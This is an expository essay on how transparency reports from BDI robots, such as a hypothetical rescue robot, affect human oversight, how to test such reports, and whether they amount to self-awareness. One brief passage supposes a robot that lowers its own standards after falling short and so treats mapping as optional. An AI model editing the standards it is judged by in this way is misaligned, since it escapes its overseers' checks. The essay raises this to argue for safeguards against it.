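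A screen is also hard to use while watching the robot. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot announce in speech which behaviours it chose. In initial experiments, this improved people's understanding about as much as the display had. Speech could suit a firefighter whose hands are full, but perhaps not in a noisy building or when several robots are talking at once.

These experiments are good evidence that a live view of an agent's goals and current activity can help untrained people understand the agent. They don't show that the view helps people oversee the agent, because the observers had nothing to approve and couldn't stop the robot.

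### Operators who review an agent's plans

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants make decisions as an operator who sends several unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency that followed Chen and colleagues' three-level model.

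In three of every eight missions, external information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the agent's top recommendation wrong. An operator who always followed that recommendation would have been right in only five of the eight. To do better, she had to compare the agent's plan with the external information. The firefighter is in the same position when she knows about a wall that the robot has no belief about.

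As transparency increased, operators performed better, trusted the agent more and found the interface more usable, with no increase in workload or response time. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance and trust calibration (how well people's trust matches the agent's reliability) but required more time and effort. This is the most encouraging result among the operator studies for an overseer who has a few seconds to veto an action. But an agent that is wrong in 37.5 per cent of missions keeps people alert, and a firefighter whose robot has been right all morning may read the same display much less carefully.

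*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes two studies of displays based on the same model. The displays helped operators perform better and calibrate their trust. Trust rose with transparency at first, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further. This needn't count against showing uncertainty, since the aim isn't to raise trust.

Extra information can do harm if people can't tell how to interpret it. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016) describes an experiment in which an agent assessed threats to a convoy and suggested route changes. Each participant had one of three levels of access to the agent's reasoning. Participants with the middle level were most satisfied with their own performance. The highest level added ambiguous information, which increased effort and complacency, meaning that participants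 relied on the agent without checking it enough.

Wright (2016), in *Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming and Its Effect on Complacent Behavior*, also found that ambiguous information in an agent's reasoning encouraged complacency, and that differences between individuals mattered. Wright also worked on the convoy study, so these results don't independently confirm each other. Still, ambiguity could plausibly have this effect. If the rescue robot's screen shows "stones may slide: 0.6", the firefighter can't tell whether the number is a probability, a measure of the robot's confidence or a score on some scale. With seconds left, she may stop trying to interpret it and let the robot go ahead. "Stones will probably slide towards the door" would be easier to understand and give her something to act on.

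The convoy experiment also shows that workload is hard to measure. On the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire in which people rate the demands of a task, overall workload fell slightly as access to the agent's reasoning increased, but psychophysical measures did not match this trend. A designer who relied only on the overall score might have concluded that the most detailed display was the easiest to use, and missed the extra effort that the ambiguous information caused.

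### Explanations from BDI agents

Most tests of BDI explanations ask people to judge a written answer rather than oversee a running agent. The early tests were small: in 2010, Harbers and colleagues tested 20 people and Broekens and colleagues tested 30. Winikoff notes that both results depended partly on the scenario, so a designer can't assume that the best kind of explanation for one action will be the best for another.

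In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to imagine a phone assistant that buys them a bus ticket home, although they usually walk or cycle. Participants rated and ranked five explanations with different combinations of beliefs, goals, preferences and links (the later steps that an action makes possible). The favourite explanation combined beliefs with preferences: no bicycle was available, there was money for a ticket, and the bus was the fastest way home.

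| Element in the explanation | Effect on the odds that people preferred it |
|---|---|
| Preference | About 11 times as high |
| Belief | About 2.3 times as high |
| Goal | About 1.7 times as high |
| Link | Down by about 69 per cent |

The result for links is tentative because only one of the five explanations contained a link. That explanation was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length instead. The result is also not a reason to remove links from the firefighter's screen, where "in order to lift stones" serves as a warning that someone asking why a phone bought a ticket doesn't need.

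Winikoff's later survey compared full explanations, contrastive ones ("why this and not that?") and no explanation. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each person read about three actions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone, with the same type of explanation throughout. They rated their trust in each system from 1 to 5:

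| Median trust | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last column has two values because the paper gives the medians for full explanations as 3.0 and 3.17 in one passage and reverses them in another. Either way, people who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who read full ones, by a third to two-thirds of a point, and the difference was statistically significant for both systems. Neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who read no explanation.

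The difference for the drone may have come from a mistake in Winikoff's full explanations. In two of the drone's scenarios, it had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanations included "I have a task to guide the first responder". The contrastive explanations left this sentence out. An attentive reader had good reason to trust a drone less if it seemed to have its task wrong. The pancake robot's explanations contain no such mistake, so the result for that robot is better evidence that shorter answers can raise trust.

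The survey also asked whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that it had than people who read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). In one of these, the drone had accepted a request to guide a responder but flew towards a charging station instead. The full explanation gave its low battery as a reason, along with its general goal, its location and the absence of new requests. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust and confidence. He also cites Kaptein and colleagues (2019), who tested a health-support application for children with type 1 diabetes and found that users who received explanations were less likely to follow its recommendations. The researchers speculated that the explanations may have put people off by telling them what they already knew.

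Contrastive explanations did not reduce confidence in this way, but they can fail to address what a person wants to know. When the drone flew to the charging station, the contrastive explanation was that it did this instead of charging its battery because it was not yet at the station. Most people would want to know why it wasn't guiding the responder, and this explanation doesn't mention the low battery. Participants preferred the full explanation in this scenario and in the one where the pancake robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two other scenarios and had no clear preference in the remaining two. They did not rate either type as better in quality.

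The survey provides weaker evidence on whether people felt they understood the system. Contrastive explanations scored higher in one of six scenarios (p = 0.041). If there were no real effect and the six tests were independent, at least one would still be significant about 26 per cent of the time.

The most important limitation for oversight is that the systems acted sensibly in every scenario, so higher trust was appropriate and the drop in confidence was a mistake. The survey can't show what happens when the agent is wrong, which is when an overseer most needs the explanation.

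An explanation may also help an investigator assign accountability. Winikoff cites a study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues (2021). Contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why?", but they made people significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

### When a fall in trust is good

Suppose an operator in the control room reviews 100 decisions by the rescue robot, 90 right and 10 wrong. Without a report, she approves 81 of the right decisions and stops 4 of the wrong ones. The table compares these results with her results using two hypothetical reports. One gives the operator facts that expose errors, such as the floor the robot is searching. The other is well written and makes every plan sound sensible.

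| | No report | Report that exposes errors | Report that reassures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions approved, out of 90 | 81 | 84 | 89 |
| Right decisions stopped | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong decisions stopped, out of 10 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong decisions approved | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Total judged correctly | 85 | 92 | 90 |
| Total approved | 87 | 86 | 98 |

With the reassuring report, the operator lets nine wrong decisions through instead of six, but the report still looks like a success on two measures. She judges 90 decisions correctly instead of 85, though right decisions are so common that an operator who approved everything without looking would also score 90. She also approves 98 decisions instead of 87, so she would probably say that she trusts the robot more.

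The report that exposes errors cuts the number of missed errors from six to two but barely changes the number of approvals. If the designer measured only how often the operator follows the robot, the report would seem to have no effect.

The cost of each mistake matters too. If a needless stop wastes one minute and a wrong decision that goes ahead takes 20 minutes to put right, the total cost is:

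```
no report                 9 × 1 + 6 × 20 = 129 minutes
report that exposes       6 × 1 + 2 × 20 =  46 minutes
report that reassures     1 × 1 + 9 × 20 = 181 minutes
```

Reading the report also takes time. If the report that exposes errors adds four seconds to each decision, 100 decisions take almost seven minutes longer. That delay is worth accepting here, but it would outweigh the benefit if wrong decisions did little harm.

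Now suppose that the operator has been using the reassuring report, and an improved version makes her trust the robot less. Her approvals fall from 98 to 90. If the eight decisions she now stops were all wrong, she judges 98 of the 100 decisions correctly and misses one error. If all eight were right, she judges only 82 correctly and still misses nine errors. A trust questionnaire could give the same result in both cases. To interpret a change in trust, a researcher has to know which of the agent's decisions were right.

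### Designing a test

A designer can start the test from what the overseer will have to do. For the firefighter, this means approving or stopping a robot within a few seconds while she deals with something else. Asking her to explain the robot's plan at a desk would be easier to arrange, but success at that task might not carry over to the real one. Buçinca and colleagues (2020), whom Winikoff cites, give this warning in the title of their paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*.

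The participants should be people who will use the report, or people with similar training. Students can help find confusing labels, but they may not know what a load-bearing heap looks like. The designer should also try the questions on a few people beforehand. Wortham and colleagues had to drop a question from their video experiment because people understood it in different ways.

The robot has to be wrong some of the time, and the designer needs to know when. It is useful to plant several kinds of error in a simulation:

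| Planted error | Can the report reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The control room entered the second floor instead of the third | Yes, in the goal |
| The robot is about to clear a heap it hasn't mapped | Yes, in the intention |
| The robot is stuck because no plan applies | Yes, in the stage of reasoning |
| The camera has missed a person under the slab | No, the overseer has to look at the slab |
| The heap is holding up a wall | No, the overseer has to know the building |

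To test whether people rely on the report too much, a designer can plant errors that it can't reveal. If people with the report catch fewer of these errors than people without it, the screen is drawing their attention away from the heap or giving them false confidence. A test that used only errors visible on the screen would miss this.

At least one group should work without the report. Another group could get a screen of the same size and style that shows true but unhelpful information, such as the robot's serial number and general purpose. If this screen raises trust as much as the report does, people are responding to the presence of a display rather than its content.

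Each participant can use every version, as in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison. But people learn from each version they use, so the designer should vary the order and use different errors in each version. If each participant uses only one version, the designer should assign the versions at random. It also helps to ask participants before the test how much they trust technology. In Winikoff's survey, trust in technology was moderately correlated with trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and somewhat less with trust in the drone (0.38), so if one group had more trusting people, the difference could look like an effect of the report.

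For every decision, the program should record what the person did, whether the robot was right and how long the person took. The designer can then separately report the share of wrong decisions that people stopped and the share of right decisions that they stopped. To set the veto period, the designer needs the slowest response times as well as the average. A workload questionnaire is worth including alongside a second task, such as answering radio calls. If people answer fewer calls when they have the report, the report is taking up their attention, even if they say it is easy to use.

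To measure understanding, the designer can pause the simulation, hide the screen and ask people what the robot will do next. The simulator supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to judge whether a description is close enough. Their answers also show whether people can distinguish an action the robot is about to take from one it has already started.

The number of wrong decisions largely determines how much the test can show. If one person stops eight out of ten wrong decisions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. With four out of ten, it runs from about 12 to 74 per cent, so the two results overlap widely. The next table gives the approximate number of wrong decisions needed with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

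| Errors caught without the report | Errors caught with it | Wrong decisions needed per version | Total decisions per version if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 23 | 230 |
| 40% | 60% | 97 | 970 |
| 40% | 50% | 388 | 3,880 |

These figures hold only if every decision is independent. But decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so a real test needs more decisions, spread over many people.

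Having the robot make more errors would shorten the test, but it would also teach participants to expect them. One compromise is to compare versions of the report at a high error rate, then test the best version in longer sessions with errors about as rare as they will be in use. If people catch 80 per cent of errors in the short test and 30 per cent in the longer sessions, they have probably stopped reading the screen carefully.

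The designer should set the standard for passing before seeing the results. For the rescue robot, the standard might require people to stop at least nine out of ten dangerous lifts before the arm moves, stop no more than one in ten safe ones, and catch hidden errors at least as often as they do without the report. If the report fails, comparing simpler versions can show why. People might catch as many errors with a version that gives only the goal and intention as with one that adds reasons and uncertainty, in which case the extra lines take up time without helping.

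A first session also gives little evidence of how people will use the report once it is familiar. The designer should repeat the test after several weeks of normal use, planting a few errors in exercises the crew would be doing anyway. By then, the firefighter may have learned to recognise a dangerous intention at a glance, or to press "approve" as soon as the message appears.

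## Whether such a report amounts to self-awareness

Dennis and Fisher call their agents "self-aware" and relate the word to a theory from social psychology. In *A Theory of Objective Self Awareness* (1972), Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund distinguished two directions of attention. A firefighter absorbed in digging experiences herself only as the source of what she is doing, which they called subjective self-awareness. If she sees herself in a mirror, she may become the object of her own attention, which they called objective self-awareness. "Objective" here means that she is the object, not that her view of herself is unbiased.

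Silvia and Duval (2001) explain in *Objective self-awareness theory* that the original theory was mainly about what happens next. The person automatically compares herself with her standards, which are her ideas of correct behaviour, attitudes and traits. If she falls short, she feels bad, and this motivates her to change or to turn her attention away from herself.

Dennis and Fisher draw ten questions from the theory that people ask about themselves. They match the first three to the items in a state report:

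| Question | Item in the state report |
|---|---|
| What are we thinking? | The stage of the reasoning cycle |
| What motives do we have? | The current goals |
| What are we doing? | The selected intention |

### What are we thinking?

If someone asked the firefighter what she was thinking, she might answer, "Whether that heap is holding up the wall." The robot's stage, such as "choosing a plan", identifies only the kind of step. The stage would be the same if the robot were choosing between two routes to its charger. To tell someone what the robot is thinking, a display has to combine the stage with the selected intention and the applicable plans, as in "choosing whether to map the heap or clear it".

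In another way, the robot's stage provides more information than a person could, because it records exactly where the robot is in the process of reaching a decision. The firefighter can usually name what she decided, but she can't list the steps her brain went through to decide it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to their mental processes, even when they know the results.

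### What motives do we have?

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the one they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a general theory of why people choose things, and that the theory can be wrong.

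Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) went further and asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in about 13 per cent of these trials, and the figure was no more than 26 per cent even counting those who later claimed to have suspected something. Researchers call this failure to notice the swap choice blindness. Some people justified the choice with a detail that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

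The studies show that a reason can be false even when it is sensible and given confidently. But they involved choices with little at stake, so they don't show that a firefighter could be mistaken about wanting to find survivors.

A list copied from the robot's stores can't contain this kind of mistake. A complete copy shows exactly the goals the robot holds, but it may not explain a particular choice. An explanation that mentions the rubble but not the order of the plans is incomplete in the same way as the shoppers' explanations. However, a developer can find the order in the program, whereas the shoppers had nothing similar to consult.

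### What are we doing?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. A woman writing a letter doesn't have to watch her hand to find out that she is writing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* gives the similar example of a person who can usually tell whether she is happy without observing her own behaviour.

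The selected intention is similar because a program can read it without watching the robot's arm. But the program looks it up in a record, which it can read late or copy wrongly. Anscombe thought that knowing what one is doing is part of doing it intentionally, rather than something one looks up in an inner record.

Her best-known example shows the difference between an intention and a report. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the list has "butter" on it and the man takes margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when the man took margarine, the mistake is in the notes. The robot's selected intention is like the list because it directs the arm, and the state report is like the notes of a detective who copies the list instead of looking in the basket. So if the arm does something the intention doesn't include,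 an engineer should look for a fault in the arm or its controller. If the screen differs from the intention, the fault is in the display.

Anscombe also pointed out that a man can know he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank. Likewise, `lift_stones` can be an accurate answer to "what are we doing?" even if the robot is also removing the only support of a wall.

### Being open to inspection

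For all three questions, a display program reads the robot's state and the firefighter uses the answer. If nobody ever vetoed anything, the robot would behave the same way with the screen unplugged. An X-ray gives a doctor accurate information about a patient's bones, but it doesn't make the patient aware of them. To be aware of its own state, the robot itself has to represent that state and be able to use the representation.

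Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, say roughly that a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing. They deliberately allow for artificial counterparts of beliefs and intentions, so the definition doesn't rule out robots. It excludes a scientist who works out her own mental states from brain scans, because with present technology she usually couldn't use the results to guide her current behaviour. A report that goes only to a screen also fails the test, because the robot never receives it.

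An agent can also represent its own goals without this affecting its behaviour. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) distinguish three kinds of system: those that can't see themselves as having goals, those that can but don't change their behaviour as a result, and those that also act on the goals they see in themselves. They built an agent that starts with no notion of its goals and, by observing its own actions and their results, learns to describe itself as trying to reach a certain state. It can then explain an action by how that action helped to reach the state. This description may be useful even if the agent's behaviour came from rules that contain no goals. Much like the shoppers, the agent would then have a reasonable account of itself that didn't match the cause of its behaviour.

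A typical BDI agent's goals, by contrast, drive its behaviour, but the agent may have no description of itself as having goals.

Chen, Faniyi and colleagues (2014), in *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems*, set a standard that more agents could meet. They describe five levels of awareness in computing systems: of stimuli, of interactions, of time, of goals, and of the system's own awareness. A system is goal-aware only if it knows a goal in a way that lets it reason about that goal. A simple cleaning robot may cover a whole floor by turning whenever it hits a wall, but the goal of a clean floor exists only in its design and is not represented in the robot itself. The rescue robot stores `floor_searched` and can check whether it has achieved it. This fits one of their examples of goal-awareness, knowing which states count as goal states.

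The rescue robot would meet this standard even without a screen, and the cleaning robot would fail it even if its manufacturer added a screen reading "Goal: clean the floor".

### What McCarthy wanted robots to observe

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wanted robots to have this kind of knowledge for their own use. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995), he counted a program as conscious of itself, for the purposes of AI, if it holds certain facts about its thinking and its state of mind. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995) lists what a robot should be able to observe about itself. It is a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that computers can't have awareness or understanding. The first column of this table is from that review, and the others apply it to BDI agents.

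| What the robot should observe | What a BDI agent may have | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Its body, power supply and communication links | Beliefs such as `arm_free` | The agent |
| Its past beliefs, observations and actions | An event trace | Mostly people |
| Its goals | Goals in its intentions | People, and the agent if a plan's condition tests for a goal |
| Its intentions | The selected intention and the queue | People, and the agent in a language such as Jason |
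| How it reached its beliefs | A trace that a program can search | Mostly people |
| Its whole mental state so far, as a single object | Saved copies of its state | Developers |

The robot already uses facts about its body when it checks `arm_free` before choosing `clear_area`, but it makes much less use of facts about its own reasoning. McCarthy wanted a robot to observe its intentions so that it could rule out possibilities that no longer mattered. For example, a robot that knows it intends to clear a heap can stop looking for a way round the heap.

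McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, thought that programs could have far greater powers of self-awareness than people, because programmers can make every part of a computer's state readable to the program. He also thought that an agent that observes its own mind should be able to change it, for instance by dropping an intention or postponing a goal. He saw little use in sentences such as "I am aware that I am aware", and more in sentences about what the agent would notice. For example, a machine might know that it will notice if its battery runs low, or that it may not notice because a sensor is broken.

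This kind of self-knowledge could prevent one of the rescue robot's worst mistakes. *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness* (Schubert, 2005) describes a household robot that someone asks about missed phone calls. The robot remembers none, but before it can conclude that nobody called, it also has to know that it was switched on and close enough to hear the phone, and that it remembers calls for at least several days.

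The rescue robot could reason in the same way before it lifts a slab. If it has no belief about a person underneath, it should consider whether it would have detected one. The absence of a belief is some evidence that nobody is there if the lens is clean and the view is clear, but very little if there is dust on the lens, in which case the robot should look again or ask someone.

### A robot that acts on its own report

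To use its own state report, the robot needs to receive part of the report as beliefs and have plans that respond to them. Suppose the interpreter stores the belief `stalled(I)` when the same goal has returned to the top of intention `I` 20 times. A programmer could then add this plan:

```
ask_for_help
   +Belief(stalled(I)) : Belief(not asked(I))
        <-  Suspend(I),
            Action(send_question(I)),
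            +Belief(asked(I)).
```

The robot is trying to clear the heap, but a beam has caught under its tracks, so the goal `heap_in_reach` keeps coming back. An operator could notice this on her screen. With this plan, the robot responds to the repetition by suspending the intention and asking the control room for help.

A tester can check whether the robot uses the belief. First, she changes the words on the screen, which should not affect the robot's behavior. Then she inserts the belief `stalled(I)` about an intention that is going well. If the robot stops and asks for help, it is acting on its representation of itself, even though that representation is false.

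The second result also shows a drawback of giving the robot beliefs about itself. If the beam slips free just after the robot stores `stalled(I)`, the robot will ask for help with a problem it no longer has. The programmer therefore needs to write the program so that it removes the belief when the intention makes progress again.

For one plan, a programmer could get the same behaviour without self-awareness by putting a counter in `clear_area`. The belief is more general because `I` can stand for any intention, including one from a plan added later. The robot can therefore apply a general rule to its own intentions, as it would apply a rule about rubble to any heap.

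Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, propose a broader self-model for Gwendolen agents. It would describe every action the agent can perform, the conditions the action needs and the changes it should bring about. The agent would compare these expected changes with what it perceives. Suppose a Mars rover has to collect a rock at one point and analyse it at another. If a move takes more time or energy than its description allows, the rover marks it as failed. After a single failure that looks like a fluke, the rover tries again. If an action keeps failing, its status changes from "functional" to "suspect" and then to "deprecated". The rover then looks for a replacement, such as another route, or learns a new description of what its movement can now achieve.

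Such a rover would use knowledge of its own abilities to change its plans, so it would clearly go beyond inspection to use. But Stringer and colleagues describe a research programme, not a working system. They assume that all reports the system receives are correct, so a faulty distance sensor could lead the rover to give up on working wheels. The agent's new plans may also need model checking again. Stringer and colleagues suggest that a controlled stop would be safer where learning from failure is too dangerous. Their self-model is about actions, so a robot would still need something like `stalled(I)` to reason about its intentions.

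### Judging oneself against standards

Even a robot with both of these would lack the comparison with a standard that is central to Duval and Wicklund's theory. The three items in a state report describe the agent but don't include a standard to compare it with. A goal such as `floor_searched` is about the floor, whereas a standard would be about the robot, for example that it maps every heap before clearing it. The monitor that Rodriguez and colleagues built does compare an agent's decisions with written requirements, but it does so for people. To judge itself, the robot would have to compare its own intention with the requirement and drop `clear_area` if the two conflicted.

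In people, this comparison can affect behaviour. Silvia and Duval describe an experiment by Batson and colleagues (1999) in which each participant divided two tasks, one pleasant and one neutral, between themselves and another person. Some participants first learned that most people thought it right to give the other person the pleasant task. In this group, a larger share did so when the room had a mirror, which makes people attend to themselves.

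A designer wouldn't want to copy everything people do when they fall short of a standard. In experiments by Duval and colleagues (1992), people learned they were either slightly or far below a standard, and could work on a task that would close the gap in 2 hours and 10 minutes. When progress would be steady, people with a small gap worked on the task, while people with a large gap tended to avoid it. When nearly three-quarters of the gap would close in the first half-hour, people with a large gap persisted too. These effects appeared only when people's attention was on themselves.

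A robot, too, should compare its rate of progress with the size of the problem, so that it doesn't start on a heap it can't finish before its battery runs out. It should keep checking itself when it is doing badly, because that is when the firefighter most needs the information.

People also change their standards. Duval and Lalwani (1999) told people who had copied out some prose that they had performed below the required standard. If the experimenter drew their attention to their own performance, they tried harder the second time. If the experimenter drew it to the standard instead, they blamed the standard, moved it towards their own score and didn't try to meet it. A rescue robot that did this might clear an unmapped heap and then decide that mapping was optional. The robot should therefore be able to read its standards but not edit them. McCarthy's view that many aspects of human self-awareness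 are "bugs" seems right here.

Duval and Wicklund's theory also includes the bad feeling that motivates the change. A programmer can make the robot drop a plan without programming in such a feeling. That would reproduce the feeling's role in the theory but leave open whether the robot felt anything.

### Whether to call it self-awareness

The term "self-awareness" is easiest to justify if it refers to what an agent does with information about itself. A robot with the `ask_for_help` plan represents one of its own current states and changes its behaviour as a result. This meets Kammerer and Frankish's definition, and a tester can check it by experiment. They also warn that a richer definition could build human biases into the concept. People call echolocation perception even though it differs from sight, and by the same reasoning a robot's access to its intentions needn't resemble a person's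 to count.

The objection to this definition is that it is too broad. Schubert points out that operating systems and thermostats also monitor themselves. He reserves "explicit self-awareness" for agents with a rich model of themselves that includes their history, abilities, knowledge and intentions. The agent must store this self-knowledge in a readable form, be able to display it, and reason with it as it does with everything else it knows. A BDI agent's stores are readable, and `stalled(I)` partly meets the reasoning requirement because it is an ordinary belief. But the rescue robot has nothing close to the rich self-model that Schubert requires.

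Being able to explain its actions wouldn't be enough to make an agent self-aware. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that moved simulated blocks, could answer questions about why it had done something, but Schubert thinks it didn't really understand its own explanations. A robot's "why?" button has the same limitation if the robot never uses the answers.

It can also be unclear what the "self" is. McCarthy noted that a person's boundary is the skin, whereas the boundary of a computer system may be somewhat arbitrary. When the route agent in Dennis's search-and-rescue rover reports to the target agent that the battery needs charging, one could describe the same code as either the rover's awareness of itself or a message between two programs.

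"Self-aware" is therefore a poor requirement in a specification. "Detects when any of its intentions has stalled, and asks for help" is better, because an engineer can test it and an operator knows what to expect. The term "self-aware" could also lead an operator to overestimate how much the robot thinks, as Wortham and colleagues' display may have done.

### Whether there is experience

Neither case shows whether the robot experiences anything. Botelho and colleagues distinguish "cold" awareness, which is having the information, from "phenomenal" awareness, which includes what having it feels like. For example, a parent whose children are in the room knows that they are there and also has a certain sensation of their presence. Botelho and colleagues claim only cold awareness for their agent and leave phenomenal awareness for future research.

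The tests in this section all detect the cold kind. The tester who inserts a false `stalled(I)` learns whether the robot uses the belief, but she would see the same result whether or not the robot felt frustrated. McCarthy (1995) thought robots could behave in any way people do without qualia, the felt qualities of experience. If he was right, no test of behaviour could show that a robot had qualia. The experiments that insert concepts into language models have the same limit, since they test only whether a model can report its internal state.

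We can read the rescue robot's program and find only lists and lookups, but McDermott's discussion of a leech gives a good reason not to treat this simplicity as proof that the robot feels nothing. We can follow what happens in the leech's nervous system, model it as a kind of computation, and seem to see that experience is absent. Yet as far as we understand the human brain, he argues, what happens there doesn't look different in kind. If looking at the mechanism were enough to rule out experience, it would seem to rule it out in people too. This argument gives no positive reason to think that the robot feels something.
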